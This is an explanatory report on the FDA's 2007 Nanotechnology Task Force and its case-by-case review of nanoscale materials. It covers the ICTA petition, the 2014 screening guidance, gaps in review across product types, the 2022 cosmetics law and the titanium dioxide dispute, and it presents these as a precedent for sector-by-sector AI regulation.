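# The FDA's 2007 Nanotechnology Task Force and case-by-case review as a precedent for sector-by-sector AI rules

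## Why the FDA decided against special rules for nanotechnology

In July 2007 an internal task force of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, medical devices, food and cosmetics, found no reason to treat nanotechnology as a hazard in its own right. Its *Nanotechnology Task Force Report 2007* favoured case-by-case review, in which the agency judges each product on its own data, under the law for that type of product, with no presumption about the technology behind it. Lawmakers now face much the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can write rules for the technology as a whole, or leave each use of it to the bodies that already oversee medicine, transport and other sectors.

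Sectoral regulation leaves each use of a technology to the regulator that already oversees that use. Technology-wide regulation creates rules, or a regulator, for the technology itself, regardless of its use. The FDA is a sectoral regulator, and the statutes it enforces further divide its jurisdiction by type of product. By law, new drugs, many medical devices, food additives and some other products need premarket authorization, which means the FDA must approve, clear, license or list the product or ingredient before it goes on sale. Most cosmetics and dietary supplements can be sold without it. The agency also issues non-binding guidance on how it currently interprets the law and what data it expects from companies.

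### What changes at the nanoscale

A nanoscale material has at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This range comes from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme; the FDA has no binding definition. Ten hydrogen atoms side by side measure about one nanometre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide (FDA, 2006).

Smaller particles have more surface area for their weight. For a sphere, the ratio of surface area to volume is six divided by the diameter, so reducing the grains in a gram of powder from 10,000 nanometres across to 10 increases their total surface area a thousandfold. Because a solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, the fine powder can be far more reactive, gram for gram, than the coarse one. Some researchers had argued that certain inhaled particles inflame the lungs more as they get smaller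 for this reason. If they were right, a dose in milligrams is a poor guide to toxicity, and some laboratories had found surface area to be the better measure.

Surface area is not always the better measure, though. In other experiments it mattered much less than surface chemistry. Coating nanoparticles with polymers such as polyethylene glycol made them less toxic to cells in the laboratory, and in living animals it changed how long the particles lasted and which tissues they settled in.

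Size also affects where a particle can go. Skin and capillary walls filter partly by size, so a compound that skin keeps out as a coarse powder might get through once its grains are small enough, and reach tissue it couldn't before. That may be useful in a drug but is probably unwanted in a face cream.

### The petition and the Task Force

The FDA announced in April 2006 that it planned to hold a public meeting on nanotechnology. On 16 May, eight consumer, health and environmental groups led by the International Center for Technology Assessment (ICTA), a Washington non-profit, filed a legal petition with the agency. According to ICTA's *Comments on Docket # FDA-2008-N-0416* (2008), the petition called on the FDA to define nanotechnology in its regulations and issue a formal opinion on engineered nanoparticles. It also called on the agency to treat these particles as new substances, with their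 own safety tests and mandatory labels, and to review the environmental impact of its nanotechnology programmes.

The other half of the petition dealt with sunscreen. Titanium dioxide and zinc oxide block ultraviolet light but look white on the skin. As nanoparticles they look clear, so manufacturers like them. The FDA regulates sunscreens as over-the-counter drugs, and most reach the market under a monograph, a rule that lists the ingredients and conditions under which companies may sell such drugs without individual approval. The FDA's 1999 sunscreen monograph had treated "micronized" versions of the minerals as the same ingredients in smaller grains, so companies could rely on safety evidence about the coarse material. ICTA pointed out that manufacturers were also patenting the nanoparticles as novel. It asked the FDA to require a new drug application for every nano-sunscreen, to declare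 those already on sale an imminent hazard, and to seek a recall.

UPI's *Groups challenge FDA on nanoparticles* (2006) reports the first exchange between the groups and the FDA. George Kimbrell, a lawyer for the groups, said they would sue unless the FDA changed its approach within 180 days. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency would look into the matter but that no data showed a hazard.

In August the acting commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, set up the Nanotechnology Task Force, with officials from across the agency. According to the FDA's *Food and Drug Administration-Regulated Products Containing Nanotechnology Materials* (2006), the formal notice of the public meeting, he wanted help evaluating the growing use of these materials. The agency had begun planning the meeting before the groups' petition arrived, so the petition was not the only reason for this work. The FDA did later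 cite the Task Force to ICTA as a sign of good faith.

The meeting took place on 10 October 2006, and the Task Force had nine months from then to report. It was already fairly clear that the FDA leaned against special rules. Randall Lutter, the Task Force's co-chair, opened the day by explaining that Congress had written most of the FDA's laws in general terms, so they could usually accommodate new technologies. He added that the agency was "not aware of any adverse safety issues" with nanotechnology in the products it regulated, according to the FDA's transcript (2006).

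### What each side asked for

Most of the comments on whether nanotechnology needed its own framework favoured rules specific to the risks of small particles. One commenter wanted the FDA to assume that nanoscale materials behave differently and to test them accordingly. Several wanted it to treat every product containing them as new. Consumer Reports' *CU comments to the FDA regarding use of nanoengineered materials* called for safety assessments before sale, to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", and for an immediate order requiring food and cosmetics companies to hand over the safety data they already had.

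Many others answered that nobody had shown any risk peculiar to nanotechnology. They considered the existing routes to market good enough, and some thought people were exaggerating the novelty of the science. They also warned that regulation could mean losing benefits, since nanoscale drugs might hit their targets more precisely and so be safer than the drugs they replaced.

The industry went further on sunscreens. In Cosmetics & Toiletries' *CTFA Files Nanoparticles Commentary with FDA*, John Bailey of the cosmetics trade association, a former FDA official, says that the agency had already reviewed and approved the nanoparticles in them. ICTA complained that the FDA had done no such review and had only ruled that smaller grains were the same ingredient. ICTA's account of the 1999 rule is more specific than Bailey's, though ICTA concedes in a footnote that the FDA had never clarified whether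 "micronized" included nanoparticles.

### The Task Force's argument

The Task Force began with the toxicology and found that results for one material were a poor guide to the next. Its best example concerns lipid vesicles, tiny bubbles of fat that can carry drugs. Positively charged nanoscale vesicles caused cerebral oedema, a swelling of the brain. Neutral ones did not, and neither did negatively charged ones at low concentrations. Because all of them were nanoscale, a rule based on size alone would have put the harmful and harmless vesicles in one class and ignored the difference in charge.

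Toxicologists can often judge an ordinary chemical from others in its family. They have long experience of which molecular structures tend to react with the body, and they have computer models that predict a new molecule's behaviour from its structure. The FDA knew of no such models for nanoscale materials. Its reviewers also had less reason to trust their screening tests. Long use had given them confidence that a molecule is less likely to be dangerous if it does not damage DNA in a dish or is not absorbed by the body, but they had no comparable record with nanoparticles. Some tests could mislead because particles in a dish sink and drift at their own rates, so the cells at the bottom may receive a different dose from the one the experimenter added. Many published studies described their particles badly or not at all.

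People mostly remember the report for its next finding: the Task Force saw no sign that nanoscale materials as a class were inherently more hazardous than all other materials, larger or smaller. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, with no general models and a patchy literature, the Task Force would have struggled to detect any hazard common to the whole class. The vesicle result is better evidence because it gives a positive reason to think the class is mixed.

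The Task Force recognized that a material's properties can change as its particles shrink into the nanoscale range, and can change repeatedly within that range. Data on larger particles might therefore fail to predict how smaller ones behave. No one could name the size at which the larger-particle data stopped being useful, because it depended on the material and the question being asked.

The whole argument for case-by-case review is that if a result holds only for the material tested, and older data may not apply, someone has to review each material. The Task Force's policy decisions follow fairly directly from this argument.

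The FDA declined to fix a definition of "nanotechnology" or "nanoscale material" because a definition that worked in one context could be too narrow or too broad in another. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called the FDA "wise" not to tie itself to a size range, but wanted clear criteria for when a nanomaterial counts as legally new. The lawyers Goldberg and Tennis (2012) observed in *Federal Agencies Signal Shifts in Regulating Manufactured Nanomaterials* that, without a definition, it is hard for companies to know which products might face extra scrutiny.

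The task force also declined to recommend a general duty to label. US law requires labels to include material facts, such as the consequences of using a product. The science did not show that products with nanoscale materials were generally less safe, so containing them was not in itself a material fact. The FDA could still require a label for a particular product, or for a whole category if the evidence later justified it. This reasoning addresses labels as safety warnings, but it does not really address the petitioners' other argument, that people have a right to know what they are buying and to refuse it for reasons of their own.

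The Task Force proposed no separate regulatory regime for nanotechnology. It considered the FDA's powers "generally comprehensive" for products that needed premarket authorization, but acknowledged that they were more limited for other products. To address this, it recommended guidance, requests for data, and research. Von Eschenbach had asked it to evaluate the authority the agency already had, and it did not ask Congress for new powers over cosmetics and supplements. He endorsed the recommendations.

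### No presumption either way

In 2007 the Task Force did not presume that nanotechnology was either harmful or safe. It wanted the FDA to ask for data on nanoscale versions of food and colour additives already approved in coarser form. It also noted that the FDA could remove the nanoscale version of a monograph ingredient from the monograph, which would force the manufacturer to seek approval as if for a new drug. Both steps allow for the possibility that an approved substance is less safe in smaller particles.

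So the two sides agreed on more than their language suggests. ICTA's main scientific claim was that nobody can infer a nanomaterial's safety from that of its larger form, and it quoted European advisers who said that experts were unanimous on this. The Task Force had said that nobody can count on the inference. The two sides differed only modestly even on testing methods. ICTA also quoted a 2007 opinion in which the same advisers, much like the Task Force, said that existing methods would generally identify the hazards but that the guidance on using them needed changes.

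They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof while the science was still developing. Kimbrell, in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*, argued in 2009 that manufacturers should have to prove a product is safe before selling it, and that a lack of evidence of harm does not count as evidence of safety. The argument adds little for new drugs, since US law already requires that proof, but it is strong for cosmetics, which may reach customers before the FDA has seen them.

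### What became of the petition

The Task Force stated in a footnote that its report did not answer the petition. The FDA had sent ICTA an interim letter in November 2006, citing the Task Force and the agency's plans to amend the sunscreen monograph, but then sent nothing of substance for years. By 2008, when the agency held a second public meeting, ICTA was calling the whole effort "process for the sake of process".

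On 21 December 2011, ICTA and five other groups sued in federal court in northern California. According to Technology Law Source (2012), they asked the court to declare that the FDA had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, by failing to respond within a reasonable time. They did not ask for a ruling on nanotechnology.

The FDA responded on 20 April 2012, almost six years after the petition. It agreed to reopen the administrative record on sunscreens but refused the petition's other requests. It called its existing safety assessment framework "sufficiently robust and flexible", and it said that regulating nanomaterials as new substances did not fit its legal authority, according to a news story, *Nanotech lawsuit dropped* (2012). The second reason was legal, so it would have applied however toxic the particles proved to be. Even so, Friends of the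 Earth (2012), one of the plaintiffs, noted that the agency had acknowledged potential new risks and a possible need for new tests.

After the FDA answered their petition, the groups dropped the suit, and the court dismissed it as moot without ruling on whether the agency's approach was lawful or wise. Kimbrell claimed a partial victory, crediting the suit with the reopened sunscreen record and with draft guidance in which the FDA told food companies not to assume nanoscale ingredients were safe. "We have jump-started them on regulation," he said. The timing partly supports him, since the FDA released that draft on the day it answered the petition. But the agency had already reopened the sunscreen monograph to ask for information by 2008, and it had issued broader draft guidance in June 2011, six months before the groups sued. When it settled its general policy in the final guidance of June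 2014, it still did not define nanotechnology or judge its overall safety, AP reported.

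## How nanotechnology products are reviewed, and which ones escape review

The final guidance of June 2014, *Considering Whether an FDA-Regulated Product Involves the Application of Nanotechnology* (FDA, 2014), gives companies and the agency's staff two questions for screening products. One is mainly about how small a material is, and the other is about the effects of that size. A yes to either means that the product may need closer attention, but it does not mean that the product is dangerous or needs a different kind of approval. The agency still decides those matters case by case.

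### The two screening questions

Under Point 1, the FDA asks whether a material or finished product is engineered to have at least one outer dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of about 1 to 100 nanometres. An engineered product can meet this point on size alone. Clumps of engineered nanoscale particles count even if they are wider than 100 nanometres, as do larger objects with working nanoscale parts embedded in them or attached to their surface.

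Under Point 2, which covers larger materials, the FDA asks whether a material with dimensions up to 1,000 nanometres was engineered to show properties or biological effects that come from those dimensions. The agency added this question because size-dependent effects can occur above 100 nanometres, and scientists had found no single size at which they stop for every material. The upper limit is a practical one, since the FDA accepts that coarser materials can also have size-dependent effects but considers them unlikely to have much to do with nanotechnology.

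The word "engineered" in both questions excludes things that are naturally tiny, such as proteins and microorganisms, and fine particles that ordinary manufacturing produces by accident. As an example of the latter, the FDA cites a study that found carbon nanoparticles in caramel. The agency reasons that people who deliberately control a material's size usually want new properties from it, which may raise new safety questions. This is a sensible way to sort products, but a cell reacts to a particle in the same way whether or not anyone meant to make it. The FDA partly concedes this in a footnote, where it says that reviewers of conventional products may still consider the effects of incidental nanoscale particles.

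The guidance sets no minimum share of particles that must be nanoscale, because the FDA saw no adequate basis for a single threshold across all the products it regulates. A company whose powder contains a wide range of particle sizes has to use its own judgement.

Like all FDA guidance, this is not binding, and a company may take another approach if it meets the underlying law. Where the law requires premarket review, FDA staff can apply the two questions. For other products, the agency says that industry should apply them, but a company breaks no rule merely by not asking them, and one that does ask has no duty to report its answers.

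### A constructed example

Suppose a company sells a mineral powder in three versions. This is an invented case, not one from the FDA's files.

The company mills the first version to 60 nanometres, so Point 1 applies, even if the powder later turns out to behave exactly like the coarse mineral. It mills the second version to 400 nanometres. Point 1 does not apply at that size, but Point 2 does, because the company chose the size so that the body would absorb the mineral faster. If the mill had simply produced 400-nanometre particles and the company had not sought a size-dependent effect, Point 2 probably would not apply either.

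The third version is an ordinary powder with grains of about 5,000 nanometres, plus a few particles smaller than 100 nanometres left by milling. The answer to both questions is no, although some of those small particles may be physically identical to the ones in the first version. The best practical defence of this result is probably that someone who swallows the ordinary powder takes in far fewer of these particles than someone who swallows the first version.

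The questions also apply when a company changes how it makes an existing product. If the company had sold only the coarse powder for years and then began milling it to 60 nanometres, it should screen the powder again.

### The 60-nanometre powder in six products

If the answer is yes, what happens next depends on the product that contains the powder. The FDA's *Nanotechnology* (2007), the Task Force's report, describes the agency's powers for each type of product. The table follows that report, adds the 2022 law on cosmetics, and assumes that no existing authorization covers the powder. It lists legal duties and powers and leaves out recommendations.

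| Product | What the maker must submit, and when | What the FDA can demand |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Laboratory and animal data before most human trials; full trial results before sale | Any further data it needs, including particle size |
| Medical device | Depends on risk, from no safety data to detailed clinical evidence before sale | A description of the materials; clinical studies if the powder raises safety questions |
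| Colour additive | A petition with identity and safety data before first use | Particle size, other safety data and, for some colours, samples from each batch |
| GRAS food ingredient | Nothing | No data before sale; it can act against the food if the ingredient is not really GRAS |
| Dietary supplement | Usually nothing before sale; 75 days' notice for a new dietary ingredient | No safety tests before sale; reports of serious injuries afterwards |
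| Cosmetic | No safety data before sale; registration, product listing and reports of serious injuries | Access to safety records; a recall |

Drug makers are the least able to avoid questions about particle size. A company must describe a drug's chemistry and manufacture before giving it to volunteers and again when applying to sell it, and the FDA can ask about particle size both times. If the company already sells an approved drug with the coarse mineral and wants to switch to the 60-nanometre version, it must file the change with the FDA, which can review the new formulation and may treat it as a new product.

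The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk devices mostly follow general rules on labelling and manufacturing. Makers of medium-risk devices usually have to show, mostly with laboratory and animal tests, that theirs is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. High-risk devices need detailed evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical data. The rules are harder to apply when the company adds the powder to an existing device, perhaps as a coating. Makers of some types of device are exempt from notifying the FDA, but they lose the exemption if the modified device relies on a "different fundamental scientific technology". The maker is the first to decide whether a nanoscale coating fits that description.

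The FDA must approve every use of a colour additive by regulation, even in cosmetics. The company's powder therefore needs premarket authorization if it tints a lipstick but not if it only thickens it, although the same particles touch the lips in both cases.

A food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, when qualified experts broadly agree, based on evidence available to all of them, that its intended use is safe. The evidence must be as good as that required for a food additive. Unlike an additive, though, a GRAS ingredient doesn't need FDA approval, and the company can decide for itself that it has met the standard. In its guidance, the FDA strongly encourages companies to notify it of these decisions but recognizes that some will go to market without doing so.

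Supplement makers must notify the FDA only if they use a "new dietary ingredient", meaning one not on the US market before 15 October 1994, and some new ingredients already present in food are exempt. The notice must explain why the company expects the supplement to be safe, but the law does not specify what kind of evidence is needed, and the company need not wait for the FDA to agree. If people were taking the coarse mineral as a supplement in 1990, it is unclear whether the 60-nanometre version is new. The Task Force did not answer that question and recommended guidance on it.

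The legal tests also differ by product. The FDA says on its nanotechnology policy page that it judges food additives by whether there is a reasonable certainty of no harm, but weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. It accepts that two products with the same level of risk may get different decisions as a result. A toxic effect that would keep a powder out of breakfast cereal might be tolerable in a cancer drug.

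### The gaps the Task Force recorded

Case-by-case review only works if the case reaches a reviewer, and the Task Force identified several ways in which it might not.

One gap in review involves products that already have permission. If a monograph, or the similar standing rule for an approved additive, sets no limit on particle size, a company may assume that it covers the nanoscale version and file nothing. The FDA can call for data or change the rule, but it first has to learn about the new version, and a company that assumes it is covered doesn't report it. The Task Force recommended guidance on reporting particle size.

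The FDA generally received no safety data on cosmetics or most supplements before they went on sale. Companies still had a legal duty to sell safe products, but if the agency suspected that a product was unsafe, it had to build the case for removal itself, with far less information than it would have for a drug. The Task Force noted that the FDA might learn from a supplement's label or advertising that it contained nanoscale material.

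The agency also could not count on hearing about injuries. In 2007 no law required cosmetics companies to report them, so the FDA saw only the reports that people chose to send. The same was true of supplements until that December, when a new law made companies report serious cases. Even with good reporting, the FDA might have missed a link to particle size, because it had limited means of detecting nanoscale materials in products or in the body.

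These gaps came from the product laws and were not specific to nanotechnology. A harmful conventional ingredient could reach a face cream in the same way. The gaps matter more for nanoscale materials because a company that relies on data about coarse particles may be wrong about safety without knowing it, and in these categories the FDA is not in a position to correct the error before sale.

### Food guidance and GRAS status

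The FDA took its firmest position on food. Its *Assessing the Effects of Significant Manufacturing Process Changes* (2014) covers companies that change how they make an ingredient already in use. An ingredient can remain safe and lawful after such a change, and the agency gives three examples where it reviewed a new process and found this to be so: carrageenan, xanthan gum and tartaric acid.

The FDA was much more doubtful about nanotechnology. If a company makes a food substance in a way meant to produce very small particles with new functional properties, it wrote, the result "likely would not be covered by an existing GRAS determination" for the conventional version. The company would then have to show that the new version is itself GRAS. The FDA knew of no deliberately nanoscale food substance with enough publicly available safety data to show this, and it expected that such substances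 would probably need formal approval.

For an ingredient to be "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), a company needs evidence that it is safe, and experts in general must know and accept that evidence. An ingredient made with a new technology could fail the second requirement even if the company's own tests were excellent, because experts may not yet have reached a consensus. The FDA did not have to presume that nanoscale ingredients were harmful, because the existing statute already made novelty a reason for review.

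In the constructed example, the 60-nanometre powder would probably lose the GRAS status of the coarse mineral. The 400-nanometre powder might lose it too, because in this document the FDA puts anything from 1 to 1,000 nanometres on the nanometre scale. The ordinary powder would keep that status, since the FDA said it did not mean to question conventional ingredients that happen to contain fine particles.

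Under the statute, which is binding, it is illegal to sell an ingredient without approval if it is not GRAS and no other exemption applies, and the FDA can stop its distribution. The guidance only recommends that companies reassess the ingredient and consult the agency. Because of the word "likely", a company can still decide that its product is an exception without telling anyone.

By June 2014 the FDA had received no petition or GRAS notice for a food ingredient with particles fully in the nanometre range, although it had received some notifications for food packaging. We cannot tell from the FDA's files whether companies were not using such ingredients or were using them without asking the agency.

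### Cosmetics guidance

The FDA's *Safety of Nanomaterials in Cosmetic Products* (2014) is mostly technical advice on testing. The agency recommends testing at least for short-term poisoning, skin and eye irritation, allergic sensitization, reactions to light, genetic damage and the effects of repeated exposure for up to 90 days. It also wants companies to study absorption through both healthy and damaged skin, because many nanoscale materials that do not cross healthy skin are more likely to penetrate skin that is sunburned or has eczema. There was no standard method for this, so the FDA encouraged companies to develop their own. Sprays also need attention because people may inhale them.

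Companies cannot assume that the usual safety tests work for nanomaterials. In the Ames test, a standard check for genetic damage, researchers expose bacteria to a substance and look for mutations. Many nanoparticles may be unable to get through the bacterial cell wall, so a negative result might mean only that the particles never reached the DNA.

The FDA was more concerned about nanoscale particles that do not dissolve and last a long time in the body than about ingredients that break down. Certain liposomes, for example, break down into ordinary molecules on the skin and may raise no safety questions.

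This advice is useful to companies that want it. But when the FDA issued it, companies did not have to run these particular tests, and the agency said it had no authority to make them submit safety data.

### Drug guidance

Drugs were the best-covered category in 2007, but their final guidance took the longest. The FDA issued *Drug Products, Including Biological Products, that Contain Nanomaterials* in April 2022, almost fifteen years after the Task Force reported.

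The FDA's recommendations on nanomaterials carry more force for drugs because they rest on binding requirements. Regulations require a drug application to fully describe the active ingredient's physical and chemical characteristics. For any nanomaterial in the drug, the FDA recommends that the company report the chemical composition, average particle size, spread of sizes, shape and stability. The company could propose something else, but it would have to persuade the reviewers who decide whether the drug can be sold.

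Much of the document describes how measurements can go wrong. For instance, a laboratory may test how much of a drug has dissolved by filtering the liquid and assuming that whatever passes through has dissolved. Solid nanocrystals can also pass through the filter, so the test would overstate the amount dissolved. Drying or diluting a sample can also change the particles before anyone measures them. The FDA advises using more than one method to measure the most important properties.

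Review is much weaker for drugs sold under a monograph. Under the March 2020 law that now governs them, companies still do not need to submit an application for each product. They are legally required to use safe and suitable inactive ingredients and to follow good manufacturing practice. But if one of these drugs contains a nanomaterial, the FDA only "encourages" the company to consider the guidance and to meet with the agency before making and distributing the drug. The company remains responsible for deciding whether its version fits the monograph. The gap that the Task Force described in 2007 therefore remained in 2022, although companies had better advice.

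### The 2022 cosmetics law

Congress gave the FDA new powers over cosmetics that guidance could not provide when it passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act (MoCRA), enacted on 29 December 2022. In a May 2026 post on implementing the law, the FDA explains that companies must now report serious adverse events and keep records that adequately support the safety of their products. The agency can access records and order recalls. Companies must also register their facilities and list their products and ingredients, according to *FDA Signals Increased Cosmetics Oversight through MoCRA Implementation and Other Regulatory Efforts*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

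These duties are binding, and they largely close the gap in reporting serious injuries. They also give the 2014 testing advice more force. A company that puts the 60-nanometre powder in a face cream must now hold evidence that the cream is safe. If that evidence covers only the coarse mineral, the FDA's guidance gives inspectors good grounds to question it.

But MoCRA did not create premarket authorization for cosmetics, so the cream can still go on sale before the FDA has seen the evidence. MoCRA also has no separate rules for nanoscale materials. An ingredient's name does not have to indicate the size of its particles, so the FDA could have the cream on its list without knowing that it contains a nanoscale material.

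By late 2026 the FDA had implemented part of the law but was well behind on the rest. It published draft guidance on mandatory recalls on 18 December 2025, according to Haynes Boone, another law firm. Ritter (2026), in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls*, reported in October that the final version explains when the agency can order a recall and what happens if a brand refuses. The agency's power to order recalls comes from the statute, not the guidance.

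The FDA has been slower to write the rules that Congress required. It was supposed to propose labelling rules for fragrance allergens by June 2024. Covington (2025) found that the agency had moved its target to May 2026, and warned that the FDA often misses such dates. A final rule on good manufacturing practice for cosmetics was due by 29 December 2025, but Crowell & Moring listed the date of even the proposed rule as unknown. This delay matters for nanoscale ingredients because, as the FDA warned in its drug guidance, the quality and safety of products containing nanomaterials can be very sensitive to process conditions and production scale. Drug makers already have binding manufacturing standards to control this, but cosmetics makers will not have an equivalent until the FDA finishes the rule.

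## Whether case-by-case review missed risks

The claim that case-by-case review missed risks could mean that people were harmed, that the FDA lacked the information to notice harm, or that regulators with special rules for nanomaterials acted where the FDA did not. The FDA clearly lacked information about food and cosmetics. European regulators have banned materials that remain legal in the United States, most prominently titanium dioxide in food. There is much less evidence either way about whether anyone was harmed as a result.

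### The record on drugs

The FDA knows most about nanoscale materials when they are used in drugs. In a 2020 progress report, it counted more than 600 applications since 1970 for human drugs containing them, half from the previous ten years. The total includes applications to start human trials, sell new drugs, and sell generic copies. It measures the reviewers' experience, but not how many products they turned down or how safe the approved ones proved to be.

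More than a third of the submissions involved liposomes, fatty bubbles that carry a drug through the body. In 2018 the FDA issued guidance for liposome drugs, its first for a particular type of nanomaterial. So the agency does write guidance for groups of nanomaterials when they have enough in common.

One of the clearer safety problems appeared after approval. In 2009 the FDA approved Feraheme, an injected suspension of iron oxide nanoparticles for anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. The label already warned of allergic reactions. Over the next five years the agency received 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and 18 of those patients died. In March 2015 the FDA added its strongest type of warning to the label and told doctors to dilute the drug and give it slowly.

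The monitoring worked, though slowly and after deaths. It helped that drug makers must report serious reactions, and that most of these reactions began during the injection or within minutes of it, when the cause was easy to guess. The case shows that the FDA can detect a risk when it knows which product contains the material and who received it. Particle size may not have been to blame, since other injected iron products can also cause anaphylaxis.

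### Titanium dioxide in food

Titanium dioxide is a harder test of case-by-case review because the FDA approved it for food decades before regulators worried about nanotechnology. The approval came in 1966, according to *FDA invites comment on petition seeking to repeal color additive listing*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Manufacturers use the additive to whiten sweets, icing, sauces and baked goods, and US rules allow it to make up as much as 1% of a food's weight.

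Food-grade titanium dioxide, known in Europe as E171, contains some nanoparticles, although its makers don't intend it to be nanoscale. They want clumps about 200 to 300 nanometres across, because pure nanoparticles would not look white. The clumps consist of smaller particles, and fewer than half of these, by number, measure under 100 nanometres.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union (EU) on food risks, reviewed E171 in 2016 and found no concern about genotoxicity, meaning damage to DNA that might lead to cancer. It kept that view in 2018 and 2019 when the European Commission asked about newer studies. Meanwhile, it had widened its nanotechnology guidance to cover materials in which a minority of particles are nanoscale, even if nobody engineered them that way. E171 now fell under the guidance, so EFSA's experts reviewed the evidence again and counted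 studies of titanium dioxide nanoparticles as relevant.

Younes, Aquilina and colleagues (2021), in *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*, concluded that the particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, though they did not cause gene mutations. The panel could not tie the damage to any particular size, shape or crystal form, identify a size above which the concern disappeared, or tell whether there was a dose below which no damage occurred. No one had run a suitable cancer study on the nanoparticles. Because it could not rule out genotoxicity, the panel decided that it could no longer consider the additive safe.

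Mice probably absorb no more than 0.5% of the titanium dioxide (E171) they swallow, but the panel estimated that the absorbed material has a half-life of 200 to 450 days. If both figures held for people, someone who ate the same amount every day would eventually carry about 290 to 650 days' worth of absorbed material. At 0.5% absorption, that equals roughly one and a half to three days' intake. This amount is small, but it would always be present, which matters if no dose is safe.

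Much of the other evidence was reassuring. Younes and colleagues found no general toxicity or effect on reproduction at E171 doses up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A 2017 experiment had reported possible precancerous changes in rats' colons, but two later studies did not reproduce them. The panel was reluctant to dismiss the finding because the 2017 team had kept the particles from clumping, and the animals in the later studies may have been exposed to fewer free nanoparticles.

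France had already banned titanium dioxide from food in January 2020. The European Parliament also wanted it banned, arguing that it only improves how food looks, according to *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)* by IFST, a British professional body for food scientists. The EU-wide food ban took full effect on 7 August 2022.

### Why other regulators disagreed

Regulators in Canada, Australia and New Zealand reviewed the additive in 2022 and did not adopt EFSA's conclusion. A joint expert committee of two United Nations agencies found it safe in 2023. The FDA agrees with them in *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods*. The agency objects that some of the genotoxicity tests used material unlike the food additive, or used routes of exposure that have little to do with eating. It adds that titanium dioxide did not cause cancer in US government animal studies.

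Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of evidence. Health Canada did not consider studies of the nanoparticles alone, according to *Watchdog group to consumers*, by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group that wants E171 out of food. Leaving those studies out makes sense if E171 stays clumped in the gut, but less so if digestion frees many of the smaller particles. EFSA's experts thought that conditions in food and the gut could affect how many come loose.

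The British review is more useful for comparison because its experts did look at the nanoparticle studies. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the Safety of Titanium dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) draws on a sister committee that specializes in DNA damage. That committee screened the studies for quality and found little evidence that either nanoscale or larger particles were genotoxic, but it had only a few well-conducted studies to work from. It also noted that laboratories had not replicated one another's results with the same nanoparticle, and that no high-quality study had properly accounted for the nanoscale fraction of E171.

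COT then calculated a safe daily intake. The highest dose in the main animal study, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, had caused no harm. The committee divided it by 100, the usual allowance for differences between animals and people and between one person and another, to get a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram. Estimated average intakes in Britain were 3.3 to 11 milligrams per kilogram, depending on age, and the heaviest consumers' intakes were 9.1 to 26. Some children's estimated intakes therefore exceeded the limit. The committee still thought a health risk unlikely, because the estimates assumed that every food in the relevant categories contained the additive at the highest reported level.

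This calculation is valid only if a safe dose exists, and EFSA's panel could not establish one for DNA damage. The animal study also came from the titanium dioxide manufacturers' association. That is a reason for care, but it doesn't explain why COT and EFSA reached different conclusions, because COT considered the study well conducted and EFSA had also relied on most of it.

### Method or standard of proof

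Without EFSA's guidance on nanotechnology, the panel might have relied only on studies of the food-grade powder and kept its 2016 conclusion. A regulator that reviews each product only under its ordinary category could easily fail to ask what the smallest particles do.

Formal definitions of nanomaterials would not have helped much, though. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation* (Shin, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's current general definition requires at least half the particles to be nanoscale. By EFSA's figures, E171 is below that threshold, and EFSA caught it only because its own guidance was broader. The FDA's first screening question would probably miss E171 too, since nobody engineers it to be under 100 nanometres. The second arguably catches it, because makers choose a size above 100 nanometres to get a white colour. The FDA's looser test may therefore be broader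 than the EU definition in this case.

The British committees read the nanoparticle studies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from EFSA's, so the method cannot fully explain the disagreement. Both groups criticized the quality of the evidence. EFSA stopped calling the additive safe because doubts remained, while the British committees called the risk low because there was little good evidence of harm. The dispute therefore seems to be mainly about the standard of proof.

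US law does not obviously set a lower standard than Europe's. For a colour additive, "safe" means that convincing evidence establishes with reasonable certainty that no harm will result. The FDA could decide, given EFSA's doubts, that titanium dioxide no longer meets this standard, and it would not need a new rule about nanotechnology to do so.

The bigger legal difference is what triggers a new review. The EU required a new assessment of every food additive authorized before 20 January 2009, and the review of E171 began under that programme. In the United States, an approved colour stays approved until the FDA acts, either on its own initiative or in response to a petition. CSPI's *Titanium dioxide* contends that the FDA has not independently reviewed the additive's safety since the 1960s. The FDA says its scientists keep reviewing new information after approval.

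### The petition to the FDA

Five health and environmental groups, including CSPI and the Environmental Defense Fund, petitioned the FDA to repeal the color additive's approval for use in food. The agency filed the petition on 14 April 2023. The groups relied on EFSA's opinion to argue that the additive no longer met the US safety standard, according to *FDA filed color additive petition request to revoke listing* (2023) on the food law blog Daily Intake.

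CSPI's *Public health groups urge FDA to cancel approval of titanium dioxide* quotes Tom Neltner of the Environmental Defense Fund as saying that the statute gave the FDA 180 days to decide. Counted from the filing date, that period ended in October 2023. A table dated 12 May 2026 still listed titanium dioxide under "Scientific Assessment", with no action taken by the FDA. The agency has said it is taking steps to speed up the review, but it had announced no decision by early December 2026.

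The FDA can act against an old additive when the evidence is of a different kind. In January 2025 it revoked approval of the food dye Red No. 3 under the Delaney Clause, which bars additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (Zimmerman, 2026) reported in November that the agency was also withdrawing approval for three solvents used to make food colours. For one use, marking fruit and vegetables, the FDA cited evidence that the solvent caused cancer in humans or animals. The industry had largely stopped using the solvents in food dyes, so this was an easier decision than banning a common white pigment.

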